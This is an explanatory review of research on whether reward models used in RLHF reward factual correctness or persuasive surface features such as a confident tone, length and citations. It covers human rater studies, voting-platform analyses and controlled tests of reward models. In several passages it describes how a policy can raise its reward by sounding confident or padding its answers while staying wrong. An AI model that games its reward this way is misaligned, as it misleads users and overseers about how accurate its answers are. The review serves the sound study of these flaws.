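# Whether language-model reward models track factual correctness or persuasive surface features

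## What does a reward model measure, and what would it mean for it to track correctness?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. People compare answers, the reward model learns to predict which ones they choose, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Since the scores come from people's choices, a high score could mean that an answer is correct, in the sense of being true by a standard independent of the people judging it. It could also mean that the answer is long, sounds confident and cites many sources, if people prefer such answers. To tell these apart by experiment, researchers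 need to be clear about what a reward model learns to predict and what would count as "tracking correctness".

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and a collection of such pairs is called preference data. The team then took a language model, removed the final layer, which picks the next word, and trained the network to output a single number instead. Finally, they trained the language model itself, called the policy at this stage, to write answers that received high numbers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes a current recipe in which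 the labels come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays it out, one assumes that each answer has some positive strength p, and that a rater prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

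P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function of the score gap. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to each recorded choice. If 70% of raters would pick A over B, the expected loss is lowest when the formula gives 70%, which takes a gap of about 0.85.

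A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten open reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as a reply. The average score ranged from about −30 for one model to about +17 for another, which shows how little a raw score means by itself. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

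The score can still predict raters' choices very well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) sorted held-out pairs of answers by score gap and checked how often raters had picked the higher-scoring answer. For a model that Anthropic trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the results lay very close to the sigmoid curve. The score gap was therefore a good measure of how likely these particular raters were to prefer one answer to another. Predictions can be less accurate for other raters. In the InstructGPT project, where raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, reward models predicted the choices of raters whose judgments were in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%.

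The loss does not refer to truth, so information about correctness can enter training only through the labels. A less common design, the outcome reward model, learns from answers labeled "correct" or "incorrect". A reward model can also be trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs in which the winner is always the correct solution to a problem. The network and loss stay the same, and only the labels change. What a reward model measures therefore depends first on what its raters were judging.

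Annotators were mostly judging several things at once. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in their final evaluations. NVIDIA's guidelines, printed in full in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, which includes formatting. Length may decide only when everything else is tied. Even within correctness, some errors count more than others. In the guidelines' example, a question about who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city should beat one with the right date and city but the wrong winner. The annotator combines all these considerations into one choice, and the reward model is trained on that choice without being given the consideration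 that decided it.

### A toy reward model

Suppose a reward model has learned to give an answer 1 point for being correct, 0.8 for being confident, and 0.5 for being long. Real networks don't contain such a simple rule, but it is enough to show the problem.

| Answer | Correct | Confident | Long | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, confident, long | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Wrong, confident, long | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
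| Correct, hedged, short | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, hedged, short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A hedge is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure".)

The model scores the wrong, confident, long answer 0.3 higher than the correct, hedged, short one, so it predicts that the wrong answer wins 57% of comparisons. This happens even though correctness has the largest weight of the three features. Correcting a wrong answer without changing its tone or length always raises its score by 1.0. Someone who ran only that test would rightly conclude that correctness substantially affects the score, but would not see that the model still ranks the wrong answer first.

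This model can also score very well on a benchmark that is easy to build. Each pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and separate coin flips decide whether each answer is confident and whether it is long. The model scores the wrong answer higher only when that answer is both confident and long and the correct one is neither, which happens in 1 pair out of 16. Its pairwise accuracy, meaning how often it scores the correct answer above the wrong one, is then 94%. If every pair had a confident, long wrong answer and a correct answer that was neither, the same model would get 0%. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the benchmark's wrong answers were chosen.

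Under this rule, a policy that cannot answer a question can still raise its score from 0 to 1.3 by changing its tone and adding text.

### Facts, beliefs and surface features

The toy rule leaves out the fact that raters have no direct access to correctness, only beliefs about it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The correct answer is Canberra, but a rater may believe it is Sydney. Whatever the rater believes, one answer may be a crisp paragraph with a link while another opens with an apology. A score could follow the facts, raters' beliefs about the facts, or surface features, which are properties of the text that can change without affecting its correctness.

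*Truthful AI* (2021) points out that a person may mark a false statement as true, out of malice or because the statement is complex and hard to evaluate. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models raters who see only part of the situation and judge by what they believe about the rest. Raters' beliefs about the AI itself can also affect their preference labels. In a human study reported in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025), people's preferences depended on what they thought the AI agent in training was capable of, and simple interventions shifted those beliefs.

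Surface features can affect a rater's choice in two ways. They can mislead the rater about correctness, as when a confident tone makes a false answer seem true. The rater may also think two answers are equally correct and pick the one with the clearer layout, which follows NVIDIA's guidelines. A reward model that gives some credit for formatting may therefore be working as intended, but it becomes a problem if that credit outweighs a factual error.

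In ordinary preference data the three mostly go together, partly because raters are often right, so it is hard to tell which one a reward model has learned. Wang and colleagues required degrees in relevant fields for science questions and work experience for programming questions, and let raters check claims with a search engine. In NVIDIA's earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters also wrote down why they preferred an answer, and a language model sorted the reasons. Factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, appeared in 90.1% of them, and matters of style in only 5.9%. This is some evidence that raters judged substance more than style, but people who fall for a confident tone will usually believe, and report, that the answer was more accurate.

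Another part of the reason is where the answers come from. For HelpSteer3-Preference, 17 language models of very different sizes wrote the answers, and each pair came from two different models. Stronger models tend to be more accurate and to write better, so in many pairs the more accurate answer will also be the more polished one. Filtering the data probably adds to the effect. Wang and colleagues excluded requests for medical, legal and financial advice and questions about recent events, and dropped pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. They had good reasons for each step, but one would expect beliefs to differ from the facts on hard and disputed questions, and a reward model trained on the remaining data gets few examples of this.

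Bai and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant says it does not know and suggests Google. The other answer is a polished explanation that puts the number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250 (the true figures are 538 and 270). Anthropic's reward models strongly favored the polished answer, although on the full test set of helpful, honest and harmless behavior they chose the better answer 86% of the time, against a reported human average of 75%. This one pair cannot show why the models preferred the false answer. They may have encoded nothing about the number of electors, they may have encoded it but given more weight to the polish, or they may have correctly predicted that raters would not notice the error. The two answers also differ in usefulness, length and tone, and a human wrote the bad one, whereas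 the training data contained only text from language models.

### Three senses of "track"

"The reward model tracks correctness" can mean at least three things, and even in the toy example, some can be true while others are false.

In the weakest sense, *correlation*, a reward model tracks correctness if correct answers in some collection tend to score higher than incorrect ones. The usual evidence is pairwise accuracy above 50%. This sense is weak because it holds for any model that rewards a feature that happens to accompany correctness. For example, a model that rewarded only length would meet it if the correct answers in the collection were longer.

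A reward model has *sensitivity* to correctness if its score changes when only correctness changes. Testing this requires matched pairs of answers that differ in one property, so that any difference in score can be attributed to that property. The toy model passes, with a gap of 1.0. In practice, changing whether a sentence is true requires changing some of its words, so experimenters make the smallest edit they can, such as one digit or one name. A sensitive model may still score a wrong answer above the correct one when the two differ in other ways, as the 57% shows. Sensitivity also doesn't establish whether the score tracks facts or raters' beliefs. If every rater knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model that has only learned to predict raters' judgments will mark down "Sydney" just as reliably as a model that tracks the truth.

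*Independence* means that the score follows correctness even when the raters' judgment does not. Testing for it requires cases where raters prefer the wrong answer and someone has established the truth by other means. This sense matters most to anyone hoping that a reward model could catch errors its raters miss, but the training method works against it. Suppose raters choose according to the toy rule, so that 57% of them pick the wrong, confident, long answer. The loss for that pair is lowest when the model also scores the wrong answer higher, by 0.3. A model that scored the correct answer higher would fit the data worse, and training would push its scores back toward the raters' preference.

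Independence is still possible. A network learns regularities across many pairs, so if raters' errors are scattered while their correct judgments are consistent, it may average the errors out. Bai and colleagues' work provides very weak evidence of this, since it compares the model with researchers whose opinions are not ground truth either. On about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, though it was trained on crowdworkers' judgments. Errors that raters share and make for the same reason each time would not average out.

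### What a reward model cannot know

However good the raters are, a trained reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the answer. If an answer ends with a web address that works today but is dead next month, its score will be the same both times. (The labels would not have helped much here, since Bai and colleagues found that their raters often preferred answers with non-working addresses.) So a reward model can track a fact only if the fact is in its input or the network learned it in training.

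Some errors can be detected from the text alone. Nikulkov gives the example of a request for the first ten numbers of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The answer has 10 where 8 should be. Nikulkov's modified reward model produces a usable score after every word or number, and that score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the later numbers come out right. Adding 3 and 5 is enough to find this error. Checking an answer about the capital of Australia takes outside knowledge, but that fact will have appeared many times in any large language model's training data. The dosage in an obscure clinical trial may not be in the text or the network.

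Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, tested reward models on pairs of answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and medicine. A language model wrote one answer with a source document and the other from memory, and the answer written with the document counted as the better one. A standard reward model, which returns a single score, picked the better answer 49.45% of the time, no better than chance. Another, which reasons in writing before it chooses, reached 54% as published and 68% after further training on 27,000 pairs of the same kind. Their own model, which was trained on the same pairs and could also search Wikipedia, arXiv and a medical database, reached 91.33%.

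The jump from 68% to 91% is good evidence that missing information was holding the reward models back. It is only partly evidence about correctness, because the labels record which answer had a document behind it, and nobody checked each pair for truth. The search tools also covered the same sorts of collections that the documents came from, so the model with tools may often have found the same page that the better answer drew on. Even without any way to look things up, a model learned to reach 68%, much better than chance, so something in the wording must indicate which answer had a source. Well-sourced answers may be more specific or more complete.

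Evidence that a reward model favors a surface feature therefore doesn't show that the feature misled raters. Wang and colleagues let their raters use a search engine, but the reward model is trained on their choices without the pages they relied on. Suppose raters look everything up and always pick the correct answer, but the reward model cannot tell which of two answers is correct. Suppose also that the confident answer is correct in 69% of pairs with one confident and one hedged answer, because language models tend to hedge when they are likely to be wrong. The loss is then lowest when the reward model scores the confident answer 0.8 higher, which is exactly the weight in the toy rule. Confidence helps the reward model predict correctness only until a policy learns to sound confident about everything.

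## Do human raters favor confident, long or heavily cited answers over correct ones?

Reward models learn from raters' choices, so a reward model that favors confidence or length may have learned that preference from its raters. In experiments since 2023, people have trusted answers more when they sounded confident and were longer, whether or not they were right. People have also overlooked most of the factual errors in assertive text. But these effects vary a lot with the raters and the questions, and in a few studies they disappear or reverse.

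### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied how much factual errors count when people give an answer a single quality score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models. One group of online workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating the same phrase or getting a fact wrong. Keeping the groups separate mattered because looking for errors seems to change what people reward. When the error-checkers also gave quality scores, their scores followed the errors more closely than the first group's did.

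The team then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the first group's scores. Refusals lowered them the most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the source text lowered them much less. The true effect of factual errors may be larger than estimated, because the second group missed many of them, and counting wrong answers as right makes the difference between right and wrong answers look smaller.

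Whether an answer was on topic also affected the error-checkers' judgments of fact. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. They marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though the answers were no less true and they had been instructed to judge facts "regardless of what the request said".

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the language models instructions about style. One told the model to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another to respond assertively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Two more asked for simple or complex language. The workers saw only the 1,500 resulting answers. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

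| Instruction to the model | Marked factually wrong by workers | Marked factually wrong by the authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers and the authors ranked the three kinds of answer in opposite orders. The workers marked errors at a bit more than half the authors' rate in cautious answers, about a fifth in answers written without a special instruction, and less than a tenth in assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect on the workers. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but being paid per pair gave them little reason to take their time. They earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

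These results don't show that caution makes a model more accurate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the table excludes refusals. If the models refused mostly where they would otherwise have made mistakes, that alone would make the remaining answers look more accurate. The samples are also small. With 300 answers spread over five conditions, each has about 60, so the difference between 12.5% and 20.3% is only a handful of answers. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to attribute to chance.

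### Does an assertive tone raise the quality score?

A third group of workers rated how assertive each answer was. These ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This may not show how much raters like an assertive tone because, as the authors point out, good answers could come across as more assertive. The wording of the rating form makes this quite likely. It listed the property as "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the answer was, and people tend to call an answer persuasive if they think it is good. A stronger model may also write answers that are both more useful and more self-assured, which would raise both ratings.

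The hidden instructions avoid part of this problem because the researchers chose them before anyone rated the answers. Answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality scores, and answers written under the assertive one scored slightly above the baseline. But the instructions changed more than the tone. When the prompt asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe under the assertive instruction. Under the cautious one, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead. A rater who prefers the first answer may just want the recipe. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that an assertive tone hides errors than that it raises quality scores by itself.

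### Same answer, different explanation

A cleaner test keeps the answer the same and changes only the text around it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with 179 people, using language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions. They wrote nine versions of the text around each answer, combining a confidence level ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each participant saw one version per question and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

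People rated answers as more likely to be correct when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, so it made them believe both more. Given one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one as more likely 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing gives 50%.

Even here, tone was not the only thing that changed. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they have the same velocity. The long, unsure explanation suggested that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together, so readers had a good reason to trust it less. Participants were also mostly unable to check what the model told them. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of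 the time, and when they chose a different one, they were usually wrong.

It can be reasonable to rely on a confident tone. Steyvers and colleagues separately analyzed the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability for its answer, so that "not sure" went with a low probability. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording misleads people when it is unrelated to accuracy, as in the full experiment, where every answer appeared in all three tones.

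Later experiments mostly agree that a show of confidence changes people's beliefs more than their accuracy. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) had 1,364 participants. Among those who saw a model's answer and could revise their own, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.0% and confidence from 66.7% to 77.7%. Among those who also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose by about the same amount, from 62.4% to 69.9%, but confidence rose more, from 68.5% to 84.5%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding explanations increased their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

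However, emphatic answers can be less persuasive than plainly stated ones. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge factual claims and matters of opinion before and after reading an AI's answer. The answers about factual claims were always correct, but participants did not know this. The answers varied in detail and tone. Those that moved people most were detailed and stated plainly, with neither hedges nor phrases like "undoubtedly". Emphatic answers also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people change sides. People were more likely to move away from the AI's position when the answer was hedged, and some of those who moved away had misread it. A low rating for a hedged answer may therefore partly reflect confusion about what it claims.

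In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the kind of explanation people saw made no difference to their confidence in their decisions, which averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 on a 7-point scale. People were slightly more confident when the AI's advice was correct. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations and asked about the answer itself, so the two results don't conflict, but this one is a reason not to assume that extra text always makes people more credulous.

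People can also favor wrong answers that have no persuasive features. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a model's answer without explanation or sources agreed with it 78.2% of the time when it was wrong and 67.2% of the time when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, and they attribute the result to this choice. Many people presumably already believed the wrong answers, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Removing confident language and citations from preference data would not prevent such errors.

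### What people vote for

Public voting platforms show how people judge answers to their own questions. A user types a question, two unnamed language models answer it, and the user votes for one. Researchers analyze the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, adding a term for a surface feature such as length:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + βd))

Here s is the difference in overall strength between the two models that wrote the answers, d is how much longer A is than B on a normalized scale, and β is a coefficient fitted to the votes. If β is 0, length makes no difference. If β is 0.334 and the models are equally strong, an answer one unit longer wins 58% of the time.

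Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found that this coefficient was 0.334 in about 12,000 votes on models that can search the web. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. To test whether the content of the citations mattered, they had a language model compare each claim in about 780 conversations with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

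So users seem to have given about as much credit for a citation that didn't support the claim as for one that did. This is worrying, but the finding is about visible evidence, not directly about correctness. A claim can be true even if the cited page is about something else, and some of the "irrelevant" cases were inferences that went slightly beyond the source. Answers with more cited claims may also be more thorough in ways that users value. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational.

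Their data also allow a rough comparison of votes with accuracy. They tested ten of the models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. With web search, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 91.2%. On the voting platform, the Gemini model won 66.7% of its comparisons and GPT-4o mini won 29.3%, and the gap was just as wide on requests for facts or summaries of facts. Users can therefore vote for two models at very different rates even when the models are about equally accurate on simple facts. But the users' own questions were often harder or more open-ended than SimpleQA's, so the Gemini model may well have been more accurate on those.

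Scientists voting on scientific questions behaved differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, collected over 20,000 votes from researchers on answers that drew on scientific papers. The coefficient for the number of citations was only 0.039. Supporting citations had a coefficient of +0.155, while irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154, so these voters seem to have cared whether a citation backed up its claim. Length mattered less too:

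| Votes | Length coefficient | Win rate of an answer one unit longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 0.27 | 57% |
| Chatbot Arena (general chat) | 0.25 | 56% |
| Search Arena, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |

(The last column assumes equally strong models. A unit of length may not mean quite the same thing on each platform, so small differences in the table mean little.)

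The last two rows have almost the same coefficient, possibly for different reasons. The last row may reflect expertise, since the 102 researchers in SciArena's first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. The row above it comes from ordinary users and may instead reflect the kind of question they asked. A question such as who invented lambda calculus has a short right answer, so more text adds little. That can't explain the SciArena result, because most questions there are open-ended, such as what the current challenges in a field are.

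SciArena's design could also explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues removed bold text and bullet points from the answers and gave both models the same retrieved passages, so a more extensive search couldn't make one answer longer. On Search Arena, models that retrieved more material also tended to cite more sources, and one model won more often with a larger search than with a smaller one. Raters there may therefore have preferred some longer answers because they were better researched.

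Ease of checking could also explain why scientists penalized bad citations and the general public did not. A researcher asking about their own field may recognize a cited paper and know roughly what it found, whereas someone asking an unfamiliar question has to open the link and read it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) includes a short review of controlled experiments consistent with this explanation, listing evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers and that citations can raise trust even when their support is weak. But the platforms differ in their voters, questions and answer formats at once, so the table can't show which of these matters most.

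### Length or content?

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena votes and estimated the effects of several features together, including how evenly an answer spread its citations over different sources and how much of its content the other answer lacked. More varied citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points for each standard deviation (a typical-sized difference between two answers), while more citations in total lowered it by 3.5 points. These results are compatible because, if the variety of sources stays the same, additional citations will often repeat sources already cited.

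In this analysis, length no longer had a reliable effect (−1.2 points, with a margin of error that easily included zero), while unique content added 4.2 points. Longer answers usually contain more information, so if an analysis measures length but not content, a preference for information can look like a preference for length. The same caution applies to the larger coefficients on the other platforms.

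Hou and colleagues also analyzed ResearchQA, a smaller dataset in which 31 annotators with PhD-level training compared answers to scholarly questions. The annotators again preferred more varied citations (+11.7 points) but fewer of them (−6.5). They also penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list (−10.1), which a careful reader can spot without opening the sources. Yet they preferred longer answers by 21.4 points per standard deviation, which suggests that expertise doesn't protect people from favoring length.

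The ResearchQA result is fragile, though, because it rests on 169 comparisons, all between the same two language models. If one model usually wrote longer answers and was also better for other reasons, the difference would appear as an effect of length, since the analysis had no separate term for which model wrote the answer.

### From raters to reward models

Good evidence shows that people who can't or don't check an answer tend to judge it partly by its tone and length, and that an assertive tone makes them miss errors. But none of these studies had people choose between a correct answer in a plain style and a wrong one in a persuasive style across many questions, so they don't show how often style outweighs correctness. In the previous section's toy example, correctness had the largest weight, but confidence and length together outweighed it. The same comparison can't be made for real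 raters because their coefficients don't include one for correctness, as the voting platforms have no ground truth for most questions.

A reward model trained on such raters' judgments can favor a surface feature less than they do, if their errors average out, or more, if they rely on information the model lacks. For example, the scientists on SciArena could open the cited papers, while a reward model trained on their votes might have to score citations by their number, variety or style.

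Hou and colleagues have some evidence that models and people judge the same answers differently. They gave the pairs of answers, without the sources, to four language models, including Skywork-Critic, which its developers had trained to pick the better of two answers. On the SciArena pairs, Skywork-Critic had no preference for length, but each standard deviation of additional citations reduced its preference for an answer by 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 points for the human voters. On ResearchQA, none of the four models reliably penalized the mismatched citations that the human annotators disliked. Citation details did affect their choices, though, because scrambling the words in the titles of cited works made all four less likely to choose an answer. None of the models had been trained on these votes, so the comparison doesn't show what such training would produce.

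Hosking and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality. They suggest that RLHF may have increased its assertiveness more than its quality. But Llama 2 also differed from the other models in its developer, its data and much of its training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward model.

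## Do reward models favor confidence and length when correctness is held fixed?

To learn which features a reward model favors, researchers have to score answers with the model itself and change one feature at a time. In recent experiments of this kind, adding a short hedge to a correct answer often made it score lower than a wrong one. An older model heavily rewarded length, while several newer ones penalized it.

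### Why correlation is not enough

Comparing the average score of long answers with that of short ones doesn't establish whether a reward model favors length, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparison the naive method. If the short answers also contain more typos, and the model penalizes typos, the long answers will get a higher average even if length has no effect on the score. Collecting more answers doesn't help if the short ones still contain more typos.

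Matched pairs avoid this problem. They give the effect of a feature such as length directly:

effect = average of [ r(answer with the feature) − r(same answer without it) ]

Ordinary datasets rarely contain pairs of texts that differ in only one property, so researchers have to create the second text in each pair. Language models can do this cheaply, and Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But GPT-4o also makes changes nobody requested. When told to change only one property of a review, it usually corrects the spelling too, so comparing the rewrite with the original measures the combined effect of both changes.

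### Rewriting an answer twice

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) rewrites each response twice. If the first rewrite changes the property of interest but also corrects the spelling, the second restores the original property and keeps the corrected spelling. The two rewrites then differ only in the property of interest.

Suppose a hypothetical reward model adds 0.5 for length and subtracts 1.0 for typos, so the true effect of length is +0.5. Both original answers below contain typos, and the rewriter always fixes them.

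| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Long minus short, one rewrite | Long minus short, two rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long original | 2.0 (long, typos) | 2.5 (short, clean) | 3.0 (long, clean) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Short original | 1.5 (short, typos) | 3.0 (long, clean) | 2.5 (short, clean) | +1.5 | +0.5 |

With one rewrite, length seems to lower the first answer's score, and it seems to raise the second's by three times the true amount. These errors cancel if the collection has equal numbers of long and short originals. With four long originals for every short one, the average is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Using two rewrites gives +0.5 in every case.

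Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a property that shouldn't affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant also fixed the spelling and scored −5.6, so the initial vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, still scored −5.6. As the team added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

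The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature. The first assumption may not hold in research on correctness, because lengthening an answer tends to add claims, some of which may be false, while shortening it doesn't. If lengthening added a false claim that lowered the score by 0.3 and shortening removed it again, RATE's estimate in the table would be +0.2 instead of +0.5. RATE therefore doesn't hold correctness fixed by itself, and researchers still have to check the facts.

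For several highly ranked reward models, RATE's estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the naive method's. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. One of the models was developed to remove several of an earlier model's biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started penalizing complexity.

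### Early tests of confidence

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions such as "What is the capital of X?" Each reply was only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", with no answer after it. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. The model thus penalized expressions of doubt but didn't reward emphasis.

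People reacted somewhat differently. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants replies with similar openings to questions about obscure capitals, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants chose to rely on the reply nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was plain or emphatic, but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

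The team also searched the preference data behind the reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a preference of that size corresponds to a score gap of at most 0.2 or so, but the reward model's gap was 5.9. The model's gap may be larger partly because raters would not normally see a bare "I think it's" as a reply, so the model was scoring text very unlike its training data. The raters' preference may also have had nothing to do with tone, because the hedged texts could have been worse in other ways.

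In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared complete answers that differed only in their stated confidence score. They took pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer, and added an instruction to state a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then made two copies of the same answer and appended a score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other.

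The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher confidence score. This is reasonable for chosen answers, where high confidence is warranted, but the models did the same for rejected answers, where low confidence would have been more fitting. When the team put high confidence scores on the rejected answers and low ones on the chosen answers, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than on the unmodified pairs. The benchmark also covers chat and safety, so a rejected answer isn't always false, and this tests confidence against quality in general.

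Leng and colleagues then trained a reward model further on examples that ranked high confidence above low confidence for chosen answers and the reverse for rejected ones. Afterwards, the model favored low confidence on rejected answers. A reward model can therefore learn to treat confidence differently depending on the answer, but ordinary preference data rarely contain stated confidence scores, so they provide little training signal for this.

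### Short and long solutions to the same problem

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough measurements, covering five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including one that led a major leaderboard at the time. The fourth, from AllenAI, was also close to the state of the art. The fifth, which Zhou and colleagues had also tested, is built on DeBERTa, an older language model.

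For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt grade-school arithmetic problems 100 times each. For each problem they kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one wrong solution, averaging 184. They then had the same model pad the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. The reward models compared the wrong solution with each version of the correct one.

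| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one | Long correct solution beats wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

(The names give the underlying language model and its size, where 8B means 8 billion parameters.)

DeBERTa's 83.7% came mostly from picking the longer text, since it did no better than guessing when the lengths were similar. Presumably it would also pick a long wrong solution over a short correct one, but the experiment didn't include padded wrong solutions.

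The newer models did the opposite. On at least 25% of problems, the AllenAI model ranked the short correct solution above the wrong one and the long correct solution below it. A user might well prefer a 171-word solution to a 477-word one for a simple sum, so it's reasonable for a padded solution to get a lower score. Fein and colleagues object only when the penalty is so large that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

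Some of that drop may not be due to length. The team rewrote each correct solution once and left the wrong one unchanged, the design RATE was meant to improve on. If the small Llama model wrote clumsily or introduced errors while padding the solutions, those flaws could also have lowered the reward models' scores.

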